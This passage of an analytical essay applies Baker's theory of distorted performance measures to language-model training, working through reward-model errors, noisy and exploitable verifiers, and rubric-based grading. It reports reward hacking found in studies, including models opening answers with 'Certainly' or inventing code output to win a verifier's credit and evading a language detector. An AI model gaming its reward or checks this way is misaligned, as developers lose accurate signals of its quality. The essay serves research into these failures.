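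Prendergast's explanation is that firms in uncertain conditions leave decisions to the agent and pay for results, but this pattern can reverse when the measure of results is distorted. Suppose a firm can't tell which of two projects is better, and their returns are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation $\sigma$. An agent who can tell adds $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$, on average by choosing the better one, but has a reason to do so only if pay depends on results. The firm should pay for results if this gain exceeds the extra cost, including any harm from distortion. If greater uncertainty also makes results easier to falsify, as when a construction company works in a country with unfamiliar accounting methods, that cost may rise faster than the gain. The firm should then rely more on paying for effort as uncertainty increases. A study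 that measures noise but not distortion could therefore find either a positive or a negative relationship between noise and pay for results.

Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2009), in *Performance measure properties and incentive system design*, studied the pay of managers at car dealerships, using two indicators of risk, two of distortion and one of how easily managers could manipulate a measure. The distortion indicators include whether a measure discourages cooperation or encourages short-term thinking. Dealerships gave the most weight to measures that did better on these properties. They were also more likely to base a second or third bonus on another measure if it could offset distortion or manipulation in the first.

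This is better evidence for Baker's theory than a simple comparison of pay with risk, because it shows firms responding to distortion as well as to noise. But it comes from a single industry, and the indicators do not quantify the angle between a measure and true value. It also doesn't measure how much profit a dealership loses to distortion and how much to noise, so it can't establish that distortion costs more.

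### The data an estimate needs

Each method needs people's actions to vary and someone to measure true value later or at greater cost. CAST needed a placebo group and a count of deaths, and the job-training study needed a control group and surveys of earnings up to 30 months later. Online companies already have the experiments but must wait for the long-term results. The before-and-after test needs no experiment, but it can be used only after an organisation has begun to reward the measure and accepted whatever harm that causes.

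The estimate of true value also should not share the measure's errors. A company might judge its sales commissions by comparing revenue with a profit figure that omits future returns of goods. Pressuring customers into purchases they will regret then raises both numbers, so revenue appears better aligned with true value than it is. An AI developer can easily obtain variation by sampling many responses to the same prompt, but still needs a sufficiently independent judgment of which responses are good.

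## What the distortion measure becomes when a model is trained

Baker's later model can also describe the training of a language model, with changes to the model's parameters in place of the agent's efforts.

| Baker's model | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| The agent's efforts, $a$ | The changes to the parameters, $d$ |
| Gradient of the measure, $g$ | Gradient of the average proxy reward of the model's responses |
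| Gradient of true value, $f$ | Gradient of their average true reward |
| Piece rate, $b$ | Learning rate, $\eta$, which sets the size of each step |
| Efforts under the contract, $a = bg$ | A plain gradient step, $d = \eta g$ |

A small change $d$ to the parameters changes average true reward by approximately $f \cdot d$. For a plain gradient step this is

$$\eta\, f \cdot g = \eta\,|f||g|\cos\theta,$$

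so true reward rises if the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees and falls if it is more. Baker's gradients are constant, whereas a model's gradients change as it learns, so the result holds for one small step at a time.

These gradients can have billions of entries, and the angle between them depends on details of the network that do not affect its behaviour. It is often easier to work with the responses themselves.

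### From parameters to responses

A response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the model's responses to the same prompt. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), estimates the advantage. The model gives several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

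Suppose a model has four equally likely responses to a medical question. The true reward is 2 for an accurate answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward model gives 3 points for accuracy and 4 for length. A training step raises each response's probability by 4 percent of its current value for each point of proxy advantage.

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward | Proxy advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
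|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and long | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 25% | 28.5% |
| Accurate and short | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 25% | 24.5% |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 25% | 25.5% |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 0 | −3.5 | 25% | 21.5% |

Average true reward rises from 1 to 1.06, although the long wrong answer has become more likely and the short accurate one less likely.

To get a general formula, let $\omega$ be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The average of $\omega$ under the old policy is 1, because probabilities always add up to 1. The change in average true reward is therefore exactly the covariance of $\omega$ and the true reward, $r_t$, under the old policy. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, point out that this is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how natural selection changes the average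 level of a trait. If the step changes each probability in proportion to proxy advantage, so that $\omega = 1 + \eta A_p$, then

$$\text{change in true reward} = \eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(r_p, r_t),$$

where $r_p$ is the proxy reward and $A_p$ its advantage. In the example the covariance is 1.5 and $\eta$ is 0.04, which gives the rise of 0.06.

Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on 15 internal features of a small language model while training it on arithmetic word problems. Each feature's covariance with the measured values of $\omega$ predicted its change at each step, with a correlation of 0.98. Since the equation is an identity, this mainly shows that they sampled enough responses. A more informative result is that features associated with high reward at the start generally became stronger and those associated with low reward generally became weaker, as expected if $\omega$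 follows the advantage. But most of this change happened within about five steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

### Correlation in place of the cosine

Two proxies can be compared fairly only over steps of the same size. The usual measure of step size is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\omega$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. In the medical example it is about 0.005.

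For a small step, the KL divergence is approximately half the variance of $\omega$. If $\omega = 1 + \eta A_p$, a step of KL size $\varepsilon$ therefore has $\varepsilon = \tfrac12\eta^2\sigma_p^2$, where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. Solving for $\eta$ and putting it into the covariance formula gives

$$\text{change in true reward} \approx \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\;\rho\,\sigma_t,$$

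where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards across responses to the prompt and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. This is a mathematical derivation, and it holds only as far as its assumptions do. The step must be small, and the policy must be free to change the probability of each response separately.

The correlation takes the place of Baker's cosine, and is itself the cosine between the two lists of advantages, with each response weighted by its probability. In the example it is 0.6, so the gain is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 1 = 0.06$. Training on the true reward with a step of the same size would have gained 0.1.

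The proxy thus achieves 60 percent of the possible gain, whereas a cosine of 0.6 gave Baker's principal 36 percent of the first-best surplus, because the principal also pays for the agent's effort and offers a weaker incentive when the measure is distorted. If a developer subtracted a penalty of $\beta$ per unit of KL and chose the step size to maximize the result, the net gain would be $\rho^2\sigma_t^2/2\beta$, and the share would again be 36 percent.

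A step in proportion to advantage is a natural benchmark because no other small step of the same KL size raises the proxy reward more. Many training methods try to maximise average proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r_p/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a step of any size, the resulting change in any other reward is exactly that reward's covariance with the rescaled factor under the starting model. When $\beta$ is large, the factor is close to $1 + A_p/\beta$, which is the small step above with $\eta = 1/\beta$, so a weaker penalty acts like a higher piece rate.

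Earlier experiments had suggested that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved that reward can grow no faster than this square root for larger steps too, provided that extreme rewards are rare enough under the starting model.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The correlation must be computed within each prompt, because training cannot make the questions easier, just as the salesperson could not bring more shoppers to town. Suppose a model has two equally likely responses to each of two questions. For the easy question, the responses have proxy rewards of 9 and 11 and true rewards of 11 and 9. For the hard question, the proxy rewards are 1 and 3 and the true rewards are 3 and 1. Across all four responses the correlation is 0.88, because both rewards are higher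 for the easy question. Within each question it is −1, so any step that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a starting policy. For a language model, this correlation is taken over all prompts together, so a reward could qualify as a proxy mainly because it distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. Similar pooling may help to explain a result in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), where agents in simulated environments pursued a proxy at the expense of the true reward even though the two were positively correlated across 30 runs. But the alignment could also have changed over the many steps for which those agents were trained.

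Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it targets a step of about the same KL size on every prompt. The average gain is then $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ times the average of $\rho\sigma_t$ over prompts. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses the correlation of advantages, averaged over prompts, as its working measure of alignment. This measure leaves out $\sigma_t$, so a prompt whose responses are all about equally good counts as much as one whose responses differ greatly in quality.

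### Models that cannot change one response at a time

Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so learning from one question changes the answers to others. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with four options and a suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, it did not learn to follow them.

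Following the suggestion never earned a reward on the test questions, so a model that could treat each prompt separately would not have learned to follow it there. This model learned to follow suggestions on training questions where doing so often led to the right answer, and then did so everywhere. The Price equation still accounted for the change to within 0.033, because Soubki and colleagues used the measured changes in probability rather than the covariance of the two rewards on the test questions, which would have had the wrong sign.

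How much the shared parameters can upset the prediction depends on two angles. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the proxy and true advantages, and $\varphi$ the angle between the proxy advantages and the change in probabilities that training actually produces. In the worst case the two angles add, and a small step changes true reward by $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,\sigma_t\cos(\theta + \varphi)$. True reward is certain to rise only if the angles total less than 90 degrees.

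Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the gain in true reward that becomes positive at the same point. For the bound to be positive, the proxy reward must rise by more than $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of the largest rise possible for a change of the same size, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards. Size is measured by the chi-squared divergence, which is about twice the KL divergence for small steps. Training must therefore achieve more than 80 percent of the possible proxy gain when the correlation is 0.6, but only about 44 percent when it is 0.9.

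Actual training may well fall short of these figures. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used two common algorithms, GRPO and proximal policy optimisation, to train models to summarise posts and to respond safely to harmful requests. At every KL divergence they tested, both algorithms achieved only a fraction of the possible reward. Drawing many responses from the original model and keeping the one with the highest score came close to the limit. That method changes no parameters, so it can make one response more likely without affecting unrelated ones. Because trained models can fall short in this way, a moderate correlation between rewards can't guarantee that true reward improves. True reward need not have fallen in these experiments, though, since the changes that didn't raise the training reward may have been harmless.

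### Why the angle between weight gradients is not unique

A developer could avoid assuming a free policy by computing the two gradients with respect to the network's weights. But the cosine between them would then depend on how the network represents its policy as well as on the policy itself.

The effect appears even when a policy has only three possible responses. Suppose the policy stores a score, called a logit, for each response and converts the scores into probabilities. A plain gradient step changes each logit in proportion to the response's advantage times its probability, so the logit of a common response changes more than that of a rare one with the same advantage. The table compares this step with one that changes probabilities in proportion to advantage, both with $\eta = 0.1$.

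| Response | Probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Change if probabilities follow advantage | Change after a gradient step on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 3 | 1 | +5 points | +1.9 points |
| B | 25% | 2 | 10 | 0 | −0.3 points |
| C | 25% | 0 | 0 | −5 points | −1.5 points |

When probabilities follow advantage, A takes probability only from C, and average true reward rises by 0.05. The logit step also takes a little probability from B, the best response, and true reward falls by 0.014. The correlation between the rewards (0.10) describes the first step, while the cosine between the two logit gradients (−0.08) describes the logit step.

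In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves every response unchanged. The gradient entries for the incoming weights then halve and those for the outgoing weights double, which usually changes the cosine. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) attributes such effects to transformations and optimisers that ignore the metric (the rule for measuring lengths and angles) that an analysis implicitly assumes. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) raises the same problem for cosines between a network's internal representations.

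The change in true reward also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns a gradient into an update. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each entry of the gradient by an estimate of its typical size. If a matrix $P$ represents this rescaling, the update is $\eta Pg$ and true reward changes by about $\eta\, f \cdot Pg$. Here $P$ takes the place of $K^{-1}$ in Budde's index, where $K^{-1}$ turned rewards into efforts when some tasks were harder than others. To predict how the next step will change true reward, a developer should therefore compare $f$ with the optimiser's actual update.

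The correlation between advantages does not depend on any of this, but it describes an idealised policy rather than a particular network. Wang and colleagues partly link the two. They compared GRPO gradients computed from correct answers with those computed from the model's own majority vote. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the cosine between the gradients, and this bound falls as the two lists of advantages get further apart.

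### No wage, no cost of effort

Some parts of Baker's theory have no counterpart in training. A model earns no wage, so noise in the reward doesn't raise what the developer pays, although it does make training steps less accurate. A model also can't refuse the job, so the developer doesn't have to make it worth taking.

A model also has no private cost of effort, so the developer need not pay for wasted work as Baker's principal did. A developer whose reward model favours both accuracy and length gets some longer answers along with the more accurate ones, and loses little if readers do not mind the length. The nearest equivalent to the cost of effort is the KL penalty, but the developer sets it and so knows it exactly.

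Without a cost of effort, a small step lowers true reward only if the alignment is negative. A limited resource can make it negative even if the reward model rewards nothing harmful. Suppose each sentence of explanation in an answer adds 1 to true reward and each sentence of warnings adds 2, but the reward model counts only explanation. The gradients of true reward and the reward model are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$, with a cosine of 0.45. If answers can get longer, training adds explanation and true reward rises. If their length is fixed, each added sentence of explanation replaces a sentence of warnings and lowers true reward by 1.

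Probability is limited too, since making one response more likely makes others less likely. Advantages already account for this by subtracting the average reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar adjustment by measuring the angle between rewards only along directions in which a policy can change. If that angle is less than 90 degrees and every action still has some probability, moving the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest also raises true reward at first. True reward can begin to fall only after some action's probability reaches zero and the policy has to change direction.

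### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, had already compared reward functions with contracts. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are nearly always incomplete for similar reasons: designers can't foresee everything, further design work is expensive, and nobody knows how to express some goals as a reward. As an example, they describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The system circled the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

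They conclude from Holmström and Milgrom's work on multiple tasks that a designer should sometimes reward a measurable goal less strongly than it could be rewarded. For example, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if the designer cannot reliably reward consideration for other drivers. Since a model has no cost of effort, this advice applies only when the two goals conflict, as they do on a crowded road.

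They also suggest an equivalent of selling the business to the agent. A company could reward a photo-tagging system for advertising revenue, staff recruitment and the absence of bad publicity as well as for correct tags. These measures may be well aligned with what the company wants, but any one tag would barely affect them, just as a warehouse worker paid on the share price can barely affect it.

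Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield place more weight on the law, reputation and conscience that surround a human contract. These supply the terms the contract leaves out, so a worker hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase in the way even if the contract mentions only boxes. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

### Wang and Huang's distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the comparison with contracts into a formal model. It has five axioms:

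- The quality of a response has at least two dimensions, $N$ in all.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than that, $K$.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among the dimensions.
- Giving the agent more tools adds new dimensions for combinations of tools as well as for each tool.

The developer gives each quality a true weight, $w_i$, and each quality the evaluation covers also has a reward weight, $r_i$. The agent has partly absorbed the developer's goals, and the alignment gap, $\lambda$, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour instead of those goals. The agent behaves as if its weight were $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$ on a covered quality and $(1-\lambda)w_i$ on any other. The distortion index, $D_i$, is the agent's weight divided by the true weight.

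Suppose a developer cares about accuracy, pleasantness and frankness about uncertainty, but the evaluation covers only the first two. Let $\lambda$ be one half, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights.

| Quality | True weight | Reward weight | Agent's weight | $D_i$ | Best share of effort | Actual share |
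|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 64% | 66% |
| Pleasantness | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7% | 24% |
| Frankness | 2 | none | 1 | 0.5 | 29% | 11% |

The agent is too eager to please and not frank enough. It achieves 95 percent of the maximum true value, and in this example the cosine between the true weights and the agent's weights is also 0.95. The cosine measures the size of the loss, and the index shows which qualities are responsible for it.

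Wang and Huang proved that the agent puts too little effort into every quality that the evaluation leaves out, as long as some effort goes to each quality. They also state that the agent puts too little effort into a covered quality if its index is below 1, and too much if the index is above 1. The example contradicts this second claim. Accuracy has an index of 0.83 but gets slightly more effort than it should, because the effort withdrawn from frankness must go to other qualities. The dividing line lies between the lowest and highest index, not necessarily at 1, and is about 0.82 here. Their claim that a higher index means more effort holds if all the true weights are equal, but it fails in this example, where pleasantness has the highest index and gets much less effort than accuracy.

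Their claim that distortion is inevitable whenever $K$ is less than $N$ depends on an assumption stronger than their axioms, namely that the evaluation ignores some qualities altogether. A one-dimensional score can respond to every quality in the right proportions, and Baker's principal reaches the first-best with such a measure. Their theorem also compares the result with the best possible one, so it doesn't show that training leaves the model worse than it was before.

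The same reservation applies to their result on tools. If half of all pairs of tools interact, an agent with 10 tools has at least 32 dimensions of quality and one with 100 tools has at least 2,575. A developer who tests five dimensions for each tool could cover everything in the first case but only about a fifth in the second. This is a good reason to expect gaps in testing agents with many tools. However, a check on the finished work, such as whether a program runs correctly, can detect many faulty combinations without testing each one.

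Wang and Huang's most practical claim is that developers can compute the index before releasing a model. A reward model is a known mathematical function, whereas nobody in a human organisation can see exactly how a measure responds to each action. They propose finding the reward weights by automatic differentiation, which software uses to calculate gradients in training, or by altering responses and observing how the score changes. The true weights would come from experts or user studies, and $\lambda$ would come from comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

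Automatic differentiation shows how the score responds to changes in the numbers that represent a text. It can show how the score responds to frankness only if someone first specifies a change that makes the text franker and alters nothing else. Rewriting responses is more promising. A developer could make an answer longer without adding information and see whether the score rises, which would reveal a bias towards length. But both methods measure only how the score responds. The comparison also needs the true weights, $w_i$, which are the gradient of true value and come from the same human judgment that the reward model was supposed to replace.

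The analyst also has to supply the list of qualities. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the number of dimensions depends on the analyst, but argue that their qualitative results do not. The index itself does depend on the analyst, because it omits any fault that nobody has thought of. The covariance formula needs only a trusted score for each response. An expert can prefer one answer to another without naming every quality that makes it better.

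## Random noise and systematic error in training rewards

Suppose a model has four equally likely responses to a prompt. An expert gives the two correct responses a true reward of 2 each and the two wrong ones 0. A reward model scores the correct responses accurately but scores one wrong response 3 points too high and the other 3 points too low. Its errors average zero within each group, so they are uncorrelated with true reward. Their effect on training depends on whether they are the same each time a response is scored.

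The table compares this reward model with one that adds or subtracts 3 points, with equal probability, each time it scores a wrong response. A training step raises each response's probability by 4 percent of its current value for each point of advantage.

| Response | True reward | Fixed error | Probability before | After, coin-toss errors (on average) | After, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
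| Correct, first wording | 2 | 0 | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| Correct, second wording | 2 | 0 | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| Wrong, overrated | 0 | +3 | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| Wrong, underrated | 0 | −3 | 25% | 24% | 21% |

Average true reward rises from 1 to 1.04 with both kinds of error. But with fixed errors, the overrated wrong response is now the most likely of the four, and continued training would converge on it rather than on the correct responses, as it would with coin-toss errors.

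To see why in general, write the proxy reward for a response $y$ as

$$r_p = r_t(y) + e(y) + \xi,$$

where $e(y)$ is the same whenever the model produces $y$, and $\xi$ is fresh noise that averages zero for every response. The noise contributes nothing to the expected gradient. It makes each step less accurate, and a developer can reduce it by sampling more responses or scoring each one several times. The fixed error has a gradient of its own, which no amount of rescoring removes. In Baker's terms, $\xi$ is noise and $e$ is distortion.

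A frozen reward model always gives the same text the same score, so its errors are mostly distortion. They can look random across a test set because the model overrates some responses and underrates others, and the developer chose the responses at random. Scoring the same response twice would distinguish these errors from random noise, because the errors would repeat exactly. A judge model whose verdicts vary from run to run adds random noise, but its average verdict on a response can still be wrong.

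Fixed errors in a reward model are dangerous when they are systematic and recur for a whole kind of response, such as long or confident answers. Training can find these errors much as Baker's informed agent finds the days when the measure is easy to raise. Overrating one particular wording matters little, because a long response seldom recurs word for word. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that under a KL penalty, a fixed error multiplies each response's probability in the ideal policy by an extra factor. In the paper's two-response example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

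### Verifiers that make random mistakes

Many training rewards come from verifiers, automatic checks that give 1 to a response they accept and 0 to one they reject. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed verifiers that make mistakes at random. Let $\delta_{FP}$ be the false-positive rate, the probability of accepting a wrong response, and $\delta_{FN}$ the false-negative rate, the probability of rejecting a correct one. A correct response then earns $1 - \delta_{FN}$ on average and a wrong one earns $\delta_{FP}$. The difference is Youden's index,

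$$J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP},$$

which is also the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that favours wrong responses.

The gradient of average reward is therefore $J$ times the gradient of accuracy. If $J$ is positive, random mistakes shorten the gradient without changing its direction, so its cosine with the gradient of true value stays at 1. If $J$ is negative, the gradient points in the opposite direction.

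For GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, Rad and colleagues derive an equation for the probability $p$ of a wrong response. In its simplest form it is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is that standard deviation. As long as $J$ is positive and the model sometimes answers correctly, $p$ falls towards zero however poor the verifier. Noise affects the rate of learning but not its fate, hence the paper's title.

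But the delay can be long. With a perfect verifier, $p$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, but with any false negatives it falls only in proportion to $1/t$. When nearly all responses are correct, a perfect verifier's rewards hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the few differences. False negatives keep the standard deviation large. If a verifier rejects half of all correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, then by these formulas reducing $p$ to 1 percent takes about five times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing it to 0.01 percent takes about fifty times as long.

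Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems while randomly flipping the results of the test suite. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
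|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The reversal below zero is clear, but the claim about fate remains untested because the runs with noisy verifiers ended well short of the accuracy reached with the perfect verifier.

The two verifiers with a $J$ of 0.3 also gave different results. Rad and colleagues connect this to their long-run formulas, but by those formulas the verifier with no false negatives should have done better, and it did worse. The equation for $p$ explains the result better. On a problem that the model gets wrong 87 percent of the time, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.55 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives. When most responses are wrong, accepting wrong ones at random makes the rewards vary a great deal,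 which obscures the few correct responses.

Random mistakes can also change where training ends if the developer uses a KL penalty. Under the ideal solution, a perfect verifier multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$, and a noisy one multiplies them by $e^{J/\beta}$. If the original model is right 20 percent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, accuracy reaches 65 percent with a perfect verifier and 40 percent when $J$ is 0.5, and longer training won't close this gap.

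Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still went from solving 5 percent of a set of mathematics problems to solving 72 percent, compared with 76 percent when all the rewards were correct. They reversed the reward for every response to an affected question, so $J$ was −1 on those questions and 1 on the rest. Presumably the model could not tell which questions had reversed rewards, and what it learned from the majority carried over.

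Some results don't match what $J$ predicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the rewards, although an average $J$ of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same kind of problems with completely random rewards, for which $J$ is zero, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why. The model may have seen the test questions before, or the algorithm's limits on how far each step can move a probability may have strengthened useful behaviors the model already had. Models from other families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

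### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and has a false-positive rate of 10 percent, so that $J$ is 0.9. Its errors could be random, so that any wrong response is accepted one time in ten, or fixed, so that the same tenth of wrong responses is always accepted. Suppose also that the model is initially right 20 percent of the time and that training changes probabilities in proportion to advantage. In the random case, accuracy rises towards 100 percent. In the fixed case, an accepted wrong response gets the same reward as a correct one, so training eliminates only the responses that the verifier rejects. For every 20 correct responses, 8 accepted wrong ones remain, so accuracy stops at 71 percent. On a harder question that the model initially answers correctly 2 percent of the time, accuracy stops at 17 percent.

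The initial $J$ is the same in all these cases because it averages over wrong responses and doesn't depend on how rare the correct ones are. By the end of training in the fixed case, the verifier accepts every wrong response that the model still gives, and $J$ is zero.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors of this kind to an exact verifier for sums of decimal numbers. Random errors delayed learning, as expected. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and usually went on to do the sum correctly. Accuracy levelled off at 64 percent, compared with 86 percent under the exact verifier, according to Gupta and Joshi's review. When the accepted word was "python" instead, the model learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

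To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy followed this quantity multiplied by the trigger's initial frequency. Apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this product is the covariance between the trigger and true reward, so the covariance formula for a small training step applies to a single trigger as well as to a whole reward. Common triggers led to collapse if they tended to accompany wrong answers and to a plateau if they accompanied right ones. Rare triggers that accompanied wrong answers usually disappeared before training could reinforce them.

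The initial error rate predicted final accuracy poorly. In one test by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted near misses on either side of the right answer, and accuracy reached a plateau. They then halved the range so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side, either overestimates or underestimates. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made final accuracy worse, probably because it pushed the model to err consistently in one direction.

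Even extreme systematic false negatives did less damage. A verifier that rejected every answer in English had a false-negative rate of nearly 100 percent at the start. One model learned to answer in Chinese, another inserted repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers, and both then learned to do the sums. A model can often find a way around a false negative that still requires the right answer, whereas an exploitable false positive lets it earn the reward without the right answer.

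A positive $J$ doesn't guarantee that accuracy will rise at the next step. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study verifiers that never reject a correct response. $J$ is positive for these verifiers if they reject any wrong responses. Suppose a model has three possible responses, with probabilities of 10 percent for a correct one, 80 percent for a wrong one that the verifier accepts, and 10 percent for a wrong one that it rejects. $J$ is then about 0.11. If the policy stores one logit for each response, a gradient step with $\eta = 1$ changes these probabilities to 9.5, 81.8 and 8.6 percent. Reward rises but accuracy falls, because the step raises the logit of the accepted wrong response more than that of the correct one, which is rarer.

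Moya and colleagues derive a condition for the share of errors among accepted responses to grow. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share grows when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,|s_H - s_G|^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if the parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. The second term grows with the share of errors, so an increase in errors can lead to further increases. In the example with one logit per response, the condition reduces to $q > \tfrac12$.

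They also prove that the training record cannot show whether the accepted responses were right or wrong, because the prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients would be identical in either case. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the accepted responses by other means.

### Leaky tests and lenient rubrics

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a widely used set of programming tasks. MBPP's original test suites have about three tests per task and accept certain wrong programs every time. A later project wrote about a hundred new tests per task. Zhang registered the main predictions, then trained one group of small models on the original tests and another on the new ones, using the same 250 tasks and the same number of steps.

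The leaky tests inflated training reward by 8.37 points. On tasks held out from training, the models trained on the new tests finished only 0.20 points ahead of those trained on the leaky tests, and the data ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. Wrong programs that passed the leaky tests did not become more common during training. Zhang examined all 2,821 apparent false positives that earned a reward in one family of models and judged 48 percent of them to be wrong. The others failed the new tests for reasons other than real bugs.

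These errors were systematic and earned a full reward, but training did not amplify them overall. A correct program earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the wrong one. Each wrong program also worked for only one task, which probably limited what the model could learn from it. Untrained models already made the same mistakes, which suggests that training merely kept them. The experiment trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps, and models that are larger or trained for longer might find more general ways to pass weak tests.

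Language models that act as verifiers have weaknesses that a model in training can exploit on many prompts. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94 percent of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the verifier tended to accept as a correct answer. With another verifier, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a less obvious form of exploitation in medicine and science. Their reward came from rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer to each question should meet. A language model, the verifier, decided whether an answer met each criterion. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria for which the model being trained had newly earned credit and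 asked a panel of three more capable models whether it deserved the credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

| Training verifier | Subject | Newly credited criteria that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

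Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. Those averages cover all the criteria, whereas the table shows what training was adding. The weak verifier often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or just mentioned the right topic. The mix of these mistakes stayed much the same throughout, so training produced more mistakes of the same kinds rather than new kinds.

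Part of the increase could occur because the model has already met most of the criteria it can genuinely meet, so false credits make up a larger share of its new credits. But training on the weak verifier also eventually harmed performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Performance fell after step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas it kept rising under the strong verifier.

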